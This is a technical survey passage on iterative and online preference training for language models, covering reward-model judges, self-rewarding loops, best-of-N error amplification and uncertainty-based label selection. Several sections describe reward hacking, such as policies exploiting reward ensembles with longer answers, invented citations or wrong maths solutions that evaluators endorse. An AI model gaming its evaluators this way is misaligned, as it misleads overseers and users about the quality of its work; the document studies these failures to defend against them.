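| A separate AI judge | What the judge learned before the loop began | The judge's fixed biases |
| The policy itself | None | The policy's own misconceptions, which training reinforces |

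Of these judges, only people can react to a problem that first appears in round three. A labeller who has read forty stories containing the word "galactic" may start marking it down, whereas a frozen reward model scores the fortieth story by the same rule as the first. People's ability is a concern as well as their cost. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that human ability may limit a reward model trained on human preferences, and that models better than people will need feedback that people can't give.

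### A frozen reward model as the labeller

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wrote a complete recipe for research groups that couldn't pay for human labels, at a time when most open projects still used static datasets. They trained a reward model on a broad mixture of public preference data, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and froze it. They then ran three rounds with 20,000 prompts in each:

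1. The current policy writes at least eight responses to each prompt, half at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and half at 0.7.
2. The reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a pair.
3. The new pairs join those from earlier rounds, and DPO trains the policy on all of them, with the SFT model as the reference.

They had also trained a model that compares two responses directly, and it was better at judging reasoning. But they chose the ordinary reward model because it needs only one score per response and makes it easy to subtract a length penalty.

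| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Static DPO | 22.5% | 22.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3% | 29.1% |
| Iterative DPO with a length penalty | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Iterative DPO with UltraRM-13B as the judge | 20.7% | 24.3% |

The choice of judge mattered as much as the use of repeated rounds. When UltraRM-13B, an older public reward model, was the judge, three rounds of fresh responses produced a lower length-adjusted win rate than static DPO. That run also had a lower training loss, perhaps because UltraRM-13B's preferences were simpler to learn, so a developer who chose the judge by training loss would have chosen the wrong one.

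Length explains part of the difference. Dong and colleagues found an average correlation between reward and response length of 0.06 for their own reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. Choosing the best and worst of several responses magnifies the effect of these small correlations. If rewards and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the highest-scoring of eight responses is longer than the lowest-scoring by an average of 0.17 standard deviations with their model and 0.54 with UltraRM-13B. With only two responses, the differences are 0.07 and 0.21. Every round repeats the selection on a policy that already writes longer answers. The length penalty shortened responses by 42%, but it also lowered the score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that may itself favour long answers.

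*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) still followed this recipe, using the group's pairwise preference model to label three rounds in its RLHF/DPO experiments. The original paper lists calibration among the abilities that RLHF tends to damage, but its benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't show how the loop affected the policy's confidence.

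### Asking a language model on every batch

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, online AI feedback, that needs no trained reward model. At every training step the current policy writes two responses, and a second language model is prompted to pick the better one. That choice is the label for an immediate update with the DPO, IPO or SLiC loss. On several tasks, human evaluators preferred the resulting models to ones trained with static preference optimisation or ordinary RLHF. A developer can change the labels without collecting new data by rewriting the second model's instructions, for example to ask for shorter answers.

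Online AI feedback depends heavily on having a strong judge, and a model can be much less accurate when prompted to judge than when trained to. On the difficult chat comparisons in RewardBench, a test set for reward models, Dong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct picked the better response 44% of the time when prompted and 65% after they trained it as a reward model.

*Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) criticises the method for reducing the judge's opinion to a binary choice. The label is then the same whether the judge is 55% or 99% sure. Soft labels, such as DP3O's, preserve this information.

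*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes nearly all of the gain from training on AI feedback to the common practice of using a weaker model to write the SFT demonstrations than to judge the responses. If that is right, most of the gain comes from the stronger model's knowledge, and a developer could bring in much of that knowledge by having the stronger model write the demonstrations.

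### A model that scores its own responses

Self-rewarding training removes the second model. Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B and two sets of human data from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. One set had 3,200 good responses to imitate. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model had written a justification and a score out of five, and the scores ranked the responses as people had. After fine-tuning on both, each round went as follows:

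1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts similar to the human ones.
2. The policy writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The policy scores each response out of five, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the average is the reward.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair, unless their scores are equal.
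5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the new policy both writes and judges in the next round.

Averaging three scores reduces random error, a remedy that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) also describes. It can't remove a bias that affects all three.

| | SFT on responses only | SFT with judging examples | After one self-rewarded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked as people ranked them | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
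| Perfect scores that went to people's top choice | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | – | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average response length | – | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The policy's ranking accuracy rose 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those came before the loop started, from examples filtered using people's rankings. The loop added the other three points, surprisingly without new judging examples. That gain was measured on a test set of only 541 responses. The policy's perfect scores were also a poor guide to people's top choice throughout. People had ranked fewer than three responses per prompt on average, so perfect scores assigned at random would identify their top choice at least 35% of the time.

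The policy's accuracy as a judge was tested on responses written by people, but in the loop it judged its own increasingly long responses, where its accuracy could have been quite different. The win rates come from GPT-4, which may favor longer responses, although a small blind comparison by the researchers themselves showed the same trend. Self-rewarding brought no improvement in mathematics or logical reasoning. A model is poorly placed to reward a correct answer when it doesn't know the fact, and accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 35.5% to 31.9% between the first and last models.

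The loop did use some outside information. Claude 2's comparisons of successive checkpoints determined when training stopped, and Llama 2-Chat, which supplied the prompts, had been trained with RLHF. The loop might do worse without this information.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that self-rewarding gains level off quickly, and attributes this to training the model's responses but not its judging. In its method, the model also judges its own judgements and is trained on the better ones. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.9% to 39.4%. The extra step makes better use of the model's existing knowledge, but it provides no way to detect a mistake the model makes consistently both when judging responses and when judging those judgements.

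### The policy's probabilities as the judge

Smaller models often can't apply a scoring rubric reliably. *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses DPO's implicit reward as the judge for models of about 7 billion parameters. The policy's preferred response is the one with the larger value of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. *SAIL* (2026) describes the same approach as attractive for image generators, for which preference data is harder to collect.

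When the model's own implicit reward labels the pairs, a weak preference can quickly become overconfidence. Suppose the implicit reward gives response A a 55% chance of being better than B. The loop records a win for A, and DPO pushes the implied probability towards 100%. In the next round the policy favours A more strongly, even though nobody has supplied new evidence about A. Wang, He and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, but it can converge on wrong labels as easily as on right ones. They suspect that this kind of accumulated bias explains why self-rewarding gains fade after a few rounds in small models.

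Their method, CREAM, has the previous round's model rank the same responses and estimates how consistently the two models agree. With a consistency rate of $C$, the loss for each pair becomes

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{label}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{reversed label})$$

At $C = 0.8$, the implied preference probability settles at 80% instead of rising towards 100%. Wang, He and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty that pulls every preference towards 50%. In their tests, CREAM improved the consistency of rewards and the quality of responses.

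Agreement between two successive models is weak evidence that either is right, since one is a slightly retrained copy of the other. If both favour long answers, they will rank those answers similarly, and $C$ will be high. CREAM should therefore help most with pairs of similar quality, where the rankings flip from round to round, and least with stable biases.

### Guarantees about confidence, not correctness

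*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the first theoretical guarantees for a self-rewarding loop. Its reward is the log-probability that the current policy assigns to the response, $r_t = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$, which is simpler than a written score or an implicit reward. The policy's most likely response therefore always gets the highest reward.

The formula for the optimal policy shows what such a loop does. With the current policy as the reference model,

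$$\pi_{t+1} \;\propto\; \pi_t \, e^{(\log \pi_t)/\beta} = \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

Each round raises every probability to a power greater than one, then rescales them to sum to one. If a policy gives its top answer a 60% probability on a set of two-answer questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time, the policy is calibrated. At β = 1, the probability it gives that answer rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, but the answer is still right 60% of the time.

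The policy does become more accurate. At first it samples the favourite 60% of the time and the other answer 40%, so its accuracy is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$. After three rounds its accuracy is 59%. This gain may help explain the successes that Fu and colleagues cite for log-probability rewards on reasoning tasks. The loop makes the policy sample its favourite more often, which raises accuracy by 7 points and confidence by 36. In this idealised case, a single temperature of 8 would restore the original probabilities, because the ranking of the answers never changed.

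The main theorem bounds how often the policy remains unsure. Let $y_T^*$ be the final policy's most likely response after $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs each. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\Pr\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A+B}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \sqrt{1/c}, \qquad B = \sqrt{\kappa_0 \big/ (1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the average of one divided by the starting policy's probability for its own top response, so a large value means the starting policy has low confidence in its top responses. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the loop gives its top response on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. Only $B$ contains $\kappa_0$, and $B$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds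 overcome a poor starting policy.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem as stated. The minimum that defines $c$ includes the starting policy, so $1/c$ is at least $\kappa_0$. $A$ is therefore at least as large as $B$ and doesn't shrink with more rounds, so going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound. A version that defined $c$ without the first policy might support the claim, but it would need a separate argument that later policies are more confident.

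Under the theorem, the policy will probably give its own favourite response a probability above $1-\delta$. The larger issue for calibration is that this counts as success even if the response is false or people dislike it. With δ = 0.05, the calibrated policy in the example above counts as a failure, and it succeeds only once it is at least 35 points overconfident. The theorem doesn't directly describe Yuan and colleagues' loop, because a written score can disagree with the policy's probabilities and so could, in principle, correct them.

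### How best-of-N multiplies a judge's mistakes

Loops that generate several responses and keep the best give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the policy can't solve a problem, and the judge wrongly passes only 5% of bad answers. The chance that at least one of $N$ bad answers passes, so that a wrong answer is chosen as the winner, is $1 - 0.95^N$, which is 10% for two answers, 34% for eight and 56% for sixteen.

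Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, analyse this effect in iterative DPO on maths problems. Their judge, or verifier, is a program that compares final answers with an answer key. If the policy solves a problem with probability α and the verifier passes a share ε of bad solutions, a response passes with probability $\rho = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. At least one of $N$ passes with probability $1-(1-\rho)^N$, and the share of passing responses that are false is

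$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\rho}$$

This share doesn't depend on $N$, so for any one problem, drawing more samples doesn't make a winner less trustworthy. What changes is the mix of problems. DPO needs one response that passes and one that fails, and hard problems rarely provide a passing one until $N$ is large. With ε = 5%:

| Policy's success rate on the problem | Chance of a usable pair, N = 2 | Chance of a usable pair, N = 16 | False share of winners |
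|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% | 5% |
| 1% | 11% | 63% | 83% |

If the dataset has equal numbers of both kinds of problem, false winners make up 19% of the pairs at $N = 2$ and 35% at $N = 16$.

Rao and colleagues had three mathematicians check 300 responses that the verifier had passed, without telling them how many attempts each problem had needed. The mathematicians rejected 28% of responses to problems that needed two attempts, 35% for three or four, and 49% for five to eight. All the responses matched the answer key, so most of the rejected ones must have reached a correct answer by bad reasoning. Training on them may teach the policy to state answers it hasn't worked out, though it doesn't directly teach wrong answers.

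In a second experiment, Rao and colleagues tested actual errors in the key by replacing 20% of the reference answers with 0. The policy produced a response that matched a corrupted answer 4.3% of the time with two samples and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. If every response has the same small chance of answering 0, the two-sample rate implies a rate of 29.6% with sixteen, so the simple formula works well here.

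More false winners did not always make the policy worse. With the corrupted key, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy after four rounds was 19.1% with sixteen samples and 12.7% with two, perhaps because two samples yielded a quarter as many training pairs. With the correct key, Llama scored slightly higher with two samples than with sixteen (21.7% against 20.7%), while Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower (56.7% against 57.8%). When each run trained on 5,000 pairs, the number of samples made almost no difference. There is good evidence that errors are amplified, but the harm depends on the model and on how much good data comes with the bad.

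PACE stops after two samples. If both fail, the policy is given one of its failed attempts and the correct answer, and writes a corrected solution. PACE then removes the final answer and keeps the solution only if the policy can reach that answer again from the remaining reasoning. With this method, Llama reached 22.2% with the correct answer key and 20.4% with the corrupted one. The run with the correct key took about a fifth of the time that sixteen samples took.

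A second AI judge is a less reliable filter than the mathematicians. On problems that needed five to eight attempts, the mathematicians rejected 49% of the passing responses, while one language model rejected 24% and another 13%. A developer with a small budget for human labels should spend it first on passing responses that took many attempts to find.

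## Choosing which responses to label: uncertainty about the reward

Some new labels reduce a reward model's epistemic uncertainty far more than others. A developer who can estimate this uncertainty can choose which pairs of responses people should label, instead of using whatever the policy generates.

### How each loop changes the uncertainty

A simplified reward model shows where labels reduce epistemic uncertainty. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers $z$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. *RewardUQ* includes a model of this kind, in which the uncertainty about a response's reward is

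$$u(z) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^\top$$

The sum runs over the labelled pairs, and λ sets the uncertainty before there are any labels. The formula uses only the difference between the two responses, so a comparison gives no information about a feature they share.

Suppose that responses differ only in detail and humour, and that λ = 1. A developer collects 99 comparisons between responses that differ by one unit of detail and are equally funny. The uncertainty about the value of a unit of detail falls from 1 to $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, but for humour it stays at 1.

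In static training these figures never change. If the policy becomes funnier, it produces responses whose reward is ten times as uncertain, which is why some static methods build in pessimism.

In a loop with passive sampling, people label whatever pairs the current policy produces. If those pairs differ in detail but not in humour, 300 more labels cut the uncertainty about the reward for detail to 0.05 but leave the uncertainty about humour at 1. With exploration, the developer looks for pairs that differ in humour, and labelling 24 of them reduces that uncertainty to 0.2.

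### Measuring uncertainty with several reward heads

The simplified formula treats $z$ as fixed, whereas training a full reward model changes it. A common alternative is to put several small networks, called heads, on one shared language model, the backbone. Each of the $K$ heads gives its own reward $r_k$. Their mean is the estimate and their standard deviation, or spread, is the uncertainty:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

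The heads start with different random weights. Training pushes them to agree on responses like those in the labelled pairs, but their rewards for other responses still differ because of their different starting weights. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each head near its starting weights, so that the heads don't become identical. Another penalty keeps rewards centred on zero. Without it, two heads could predict identical preferences while one scored every response five points higher, and the spread between their rewards would wrongly suggest high uncertainty.

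Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, added 100 heads to a model with 9 billion parameters, which increased its size by less than 5%. They avoid the problem of shifted scores by measuring the spread of predicted preference probabilities. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the labeller compares the pair, out of 120 possible pairs, whose predicted probability varies most across the heads. For a prompt asking whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative, the heads' predictions varied least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." and most for "positive" against "Neutral."

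### Three candidates and three rules

Suppose the policy has written three responses to a prompt, and the heads give these estimates:

| Response | Mean reward | Spread | Mean minus spread | Mean plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

A greedy rule sends the two responses with the highest means, A and B, for labelling. An optimistic rule ranks responses by mean plus spread and sends B and C. A pessimistic rule ranks them by mean minus spread and sends A and C.

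If the heads' errors on different responses are independent, the reward gap has a spread of 1.39 for B and C, 1.20 for A and B, and 0.71 for A and C. The optimistic rule therefore picks the most uncertain comparison, B and C. The mean rewards imply a 57% chance that people prefer B to C, but moving the gap by one spread changes that to 25% or 84%. For A and C, the range is only 45% to 77%. Pessimism is a poor way to choose which responses to label, though it is a sensible way to choose which one a user sees, since A is almost certainly decent.

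The answer changes when errors are correlated. Suppose B and C are both written as dialogues, and the heads differ mainly in how much they reward dialogue. Heads that score B highly then score C highly too. With perfect correlation, the spread of the gap between B and C is only 0.5, and comparing A with B would be more informative. The optimistic rule still picks B and C because it evaluates each response separately, whereas the rule of Asghari and colleagues evaluates the whole pair and would pick A and B.

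### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid estimating uncertainty altogether. Many reward functions fit a limited set of labels about equally well. Their method, VPO, favours those that promise a high value when new labels are coming, and those that promise a low value when the dataset is fixed. Let $L(r)$ be the usual reward-model loss summed over the labels, and $J^*(r)$ the highest value of the KL-penalised objective that any policy could reach under reward $r$. VPO chooses

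$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \big[L(r) - s\,\alpha\,J^*(r)\big]$$

with $s = +1$ online and $s = -1$ offline, and α setting the strength. If the optimistic choice overrates some kind of response, the policy should write it, labellers should reject it, and the new labels then correct the reward. In static training no correction would come, so the sign is reversed.

Computing $J^*(r)$ seems to require training a new policy for every candidate reward function. The formula for the optimal policy avoids this, because $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt. $J^*(r)$ is the average of that quantity, so one can average over responses from any distribution. Cen and colleagues pick a fixed distribution $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which could be the SFT model, and shift the rewards so that their average under it is zero. This gives

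$$J^*(r) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

VPO is therefore DPO with one extra term. Online, the term makes typical responses from $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ less likely, which encourages the policy to try others. Offline, it makes them more likely, which discourages the policy from moving away from them. Cen and colleagues call the shift "reward calibration", but it only fixes an arbitrary constant and doesn't make preference probabilities more accurate.

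The measured gain from online optimism is small. On TL;DR, with a language model as the judge, VPO won 45.0% of direct comparisons with online DPO, lost 40.7% and tied the rest. In a static-data experiment on multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy declined as training continued, but VPO's did not.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that VPO can repeatedly choose uninformative comparisons. In its example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ generates the good one more than half the time. If the first comparison leaves out the good response, the rewards of the two bad ones relative to it remain unknown, so optimism favours both. VPO draws both members of the next pair from the resulting policy, so the labeller keeps comparing the two bad responses with each other. These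 comparisons don't show how either one compares with the good response. The pair of dialogues above has the same problem.

The policy has at least a 16% chance of staying at least 0.5 below the best objective value for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method allows. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Pairing each new response with one from a fixed reference model can also fail, because if that model mostly writes poor responses, the new one nearly always wins and the label adds little information.

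Li and Yan instead pair a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, and update $\pi_{\text{cal}}$ every round. They prove that this removes the exponential delay, though only for a single prompt with a finite list of responses. The method is easy to adopt because a developer usually already has the previous checkpoint.

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) makes a different criticism, proving that under a KL penalty, adding $J^*(r)$ to the reward model's training has no effect on the policy. Intuitively, raising every reward by the same constant increases $J^*(r)$ without changing any preference. However, VPO's shift fixes that constant, so the proof doesn't apply to the loss that Cen and colleagues trained. Li and colleagues accept that practical versions of these bonuses have worked, and show that their framework includes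 them.

Their replacement, GEB, pushes the policy towards responses that the reference model rarely produces. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, three versions of GEB won 74.3–75.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 73.1% for iterative DPO and 71.6% for VPO. The gain was larger on maths, where Li and colleagues trained on problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. With GEB, the model solved 28.2–29.5% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts, compared with 23.2% with DPO. Exploration seems most useful when good responses exist but the model rarely produces them.

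Bonuses like these use rarity as a proxy for uncertainty. A response can be rare because nobody has tried it or because it is plainly bad, and it gets the same bonus in both cases until labels are available. The spread of predictions across reward heads can distinguish these cases, provided it is a good measure of the uncertainty that more labels would reduce.

### How many labels exploration saves

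Asghari and colleagues report the largest reduction in labels. Their 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy learned from choices simulated by a larger reward model, which was trained on real human choices. With fewer than 20,000 simulated choices, the exploring method matched RLHF trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses.

That tenfold saving comes from updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices and from choosing the most uncertain pairs. A version with the same frequent updates but randomly chosen pairs also beat the static baseline, though choosing uncertain pairs did better still. Earlier online runs improved and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive ε to the policy update, which raises a response's probability in proportion to $p - \tfrac12 + \epsilon$, where $p$ is its predicted chance of winning.

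They also project that a million labels could achieve what would otherwise take a billion. This assumes that the static curve holds for 5,000 times more labels than they tested. They also used the simulator to score the results, so, as with any gold reward model, the scores don't reveal its mistakes.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, save labels by skipping some prompts. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and every reward model in an ensemble votes for its favourite. If a share $\hat p_j$ of the votes goes to response $j$, the disagreement is

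$$-\sum_j \hat p_j \log \hat p_j$$

The entropy of the votes, in nats, is 0 when they are unanimous, 0.50 when ten votes split 8:2, and 1.61 when they divide evenly among five responses. AERO splits each batch into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group. The labeller handles prompts in the high-entropy group, and the ensemble labels one confident pair for each prompt in the low-entropy group. The ensemble's labels are used to train only the policy, so that the ensemble isn't trained on its own predictions.

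AERO also removes pairs on which people are probably split. If every reward model gives a response a 50% chance of winning, a label would probably be random, so AERO drops the pair. If half of the models give the response a 5% chance and half give it 95%, the average is still 50%, but AERO keeps the pair because a label would help to show which half is right.

The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of labels in brackets. SEA is an earlier method that also explores with an ensemble.

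| Starting model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO used 30–40% fewer labels than SEA and less than half as many as online DPO. To test whether disagreement mattered, Singhal and colleagues sent the labeller the same share of prompts, chosen at random. The random version had a lower average win rate at every number of labels they compared. Their labeller was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, whereas human labellers would be noisier.

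*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found that labeling uncertain pairs of responses can be worse than labeling random pairs. Thirty language models answered each UltraFeedback prompt, an ensemble of heads scored the answers, and a selection rule picked two for an AI judge to compare. The heads learned from each new batch of labels. The team then used each finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The gains below are in percentage points over the starting model.

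| Rule for choosing the pair | DPO policy, mean of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that may be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32B model's response over a 0.6B model's, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

DeltaUCB, the rule in the fourth row, compares one response's upper bound with another's lower bound. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen with this rule produced a better DPO policy than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed more data, about 40,000 pairs, to match training on the full original dataset.

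This result probably differs from that of Asghari and colleagues because the policy uses the labels differently. In their method, a label on an uncertain pair improves the reward model. The policy then also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, which usually differ clearly. ActiveUltraFeedback uses the uncertain pair itself as a DPO example, and DPO treats the preferred response as a definite winner even when the preference is close to 50/50. Labels chosen to reduce uncertainty therefore suit a loop with a separate reward model, while plain DPO needs pairs with a clear difference in quality.

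The best DPO result, in the last row, needed no labels at all, so benchmark scores may be a poor measure of label efficiency. The reward-model column is a better guide to what was learned from the labels. In that column, choosing uncertain pairs scored 1.9 points higher than choosing random ones, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. All the responses came from other models, and the policy didn't change during labelling, so the experiment tests how to build a stored dataset more than how to run an online loop.

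### When the heads agree on a mistake

All these savings depend on the spread being larger where the reward model is more likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this by turning the spread into bounds on the preference probability. In the example above, setting bounds one spread above and below each reward puts the chance that people prefer B to A between 18% and 75%. If people prefer the first response in 85% of pairs with an upper bound of 75%, the bound is ten percentage points too low. *RewardUQ* averages such violations across bins. Because bounds of 0% and 100% would never be violated, it also counts how often the model is confidently right and how often it is confidently wrong.

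The bounds held fairly well for reward models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. On RewardBench, the average violation was below one percentage point, and the ordinary ECE was below 0.1. But larger models were more often overconfident, and the bounds from an ensemble of heads became much worse on a general-purpose backbone with 32 billion parameters. Heads on a frozen backbone worked considerably better when the backbone had already been trained as a reward model.

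*RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training, so these figures describe responses in a fixed benchmark. Policy training selects responses for their high scores, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that a useful guarantee must cover the selected response, not just give good bounds on average.

If every spread is half as large as it should be, the ranking of pairs by spread stays the same, but the optimistic rule's choices can change because it adds the spread to the mean. In the three-response example, halving the spreads makes the optimistic rule choose A and B instead of B and C. A developer can correct a uniform error by multiplying all the spreads by the same number.

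An error that every head shares is much worse, because the spread is then small where labels are needed. Heads on one backbone are especially prone to this. If the backbone produces nearly the same numbers for a real citation and an invented one, no head can separate them, and all 100 may score a response higher for including the invented citation. Separate reward models differ more, particularly if their pre-training differed, and models from successive rounds, like those of Wolf and colleagues, were also trained on different data.

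Even separate models share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes five ways policies exploited whole ensembles by changing their responses in ways that every member rated as an improvement. In one case, responses doubled in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school maths with several language models as evaluators. Accuracy rose, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, as the policy found wrong solutions that most evaluators endorsed.

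When the ensemble's heads agree on a mistake, a loop that labels only uncertain pairs doesn't request labels for the affected pairs, so the policy can exploit the mistake repeatedly. Passive sampling would occasionally catch it. AERO is more vulnerable because, when the heads agree, it uses the ensemble's own label instead of an outside one. It also sets its threshold relative to each batch, so some prompts get automatic labels even when the ensemble is unsure about all of them.

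A developer should therefore choose some pairs at random, regardless of what the heads predict. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 labels in a round go to random pairs, and 30 of those pairs compare a response that has an invented citation with one that doesn't. If the heads predict an 88% chance that people will prefer the response with the invented citation, it should win about 26 times. If it wins only 12 times, the error is obvious even though the heads agreed.

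The random pairs should also be used to check reward calibration, because pairs chosen for uncertainty or large gaps don't represent the policy's usual responses. Some random pairs should include a response from an earlier policy, in case all the new responses share the same fault, as with the "galactic" stories.

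## Setting the reference model, the share of fresh data and the size of each update

After each round of labelling, the developer decides how far the new labels may move the policy. β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which can itself change between rounds. Dong and colleagues kept the SFT model as the reference in every round. Other developers use the policy from the previous round, so the penalty applies only to movement within a round and nothing limits the total movement across rounds. The developer also chooses what share of the compared responses comes from the latest policy rather than an older source. Some combinations of these settings make the policy swing back and forth, or settle on a single response, even when every label is correct.

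### The case for a moving reference model

The usual argument for updating the reference model during training is that a fixed one becomes outdated. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the log-ratio between policy and reference grows as the policy improves, until the penalty dominates the loss and prevents further progress. TR-DPO, a version of DPO designed to avoid this, regularly replaces the reference model with a weighted average of itself and the current policy.

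*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) makes a related argument about preferred responses that the reference model almost never generates. Suppose the reference model gives the winner a probability of one in a million and the loser one in a hundred. The DPO loss depends only on changes relative to the reference model. If training raises the winner to one in a thousand and leaves the loser unchanged, the margin is log 1,000, or 6.9. At β = 1 that implies a 99.9% preference for the winner, so the loss is close to zero and training on this pair almost stops. But the policy is ten times as likely to generate the loser as the winner. Making this policy the new reference model resets the margin to zero, so training on the pair can continue.

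Both arguments treat the penalty as an obstacle to progress, but it is also a guard against over-optimisation.

### One formula for the whole loop

In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues work out what happens to the policy over many rounds. They consider one prompt with a finite list of responses, where people prefer response $i$ to response $j$ with probability $P_{ij}$. Their model has three settings:

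- ρ is how far the reference model follows the latest policy, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (replaced every round). It has nothing to do with the margin ρ in the DPO loss.
- λ is the on-policy share, the fraction of compared responses that the latest policy writes. The rest come from a fixed source $\pi_0$.
- η is the update strength, equal to 1/β.

In round $t$, the reference model and the distribution of compared responses are

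$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\,\rho}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-\rho}, \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0$$

and IPO then produces the next policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t)}(i)\; e^{\,\eta\, w_t(i)}, \qquad w_t(i) = \sum_j \mu_t(j)\,P_{ij}$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy again, where the reward $w_t(i)$ is the chance that response $i$ beats a response drawn from the round's mixture. In this model, labels are unlimited and the policy reaches the optimum in every round.

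If the loop settles, the policy is the same before and after an update. Substituting one policy for both and solving gives

$$\pi(i) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(i)\; e^{\,\eta\, w(i)/(1-\rho)}$$

So a loop with a partly moving reference model ends at the same policy as a loop with a fixed reference model and a penalty of β(1 − ρ). The long-run penalty is half the developer's chosen β at ρ = 0.5, a tenth of it at ρ = 0.9, and zero at ρ = 1.

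### Two responses and a steady majority

Suppose a prompt has two responses and 80% of people prefer the first. Its win rate is then 0.3 higher than the other's, whatever the mixture of samples. The log-odds of the favourite, $\ell_t$, follow

$$\ell_{t+1} = \rho\,\ell_t + (1-\rho)\,\ell_{\text{ref}} + 0.3\,\eta$$

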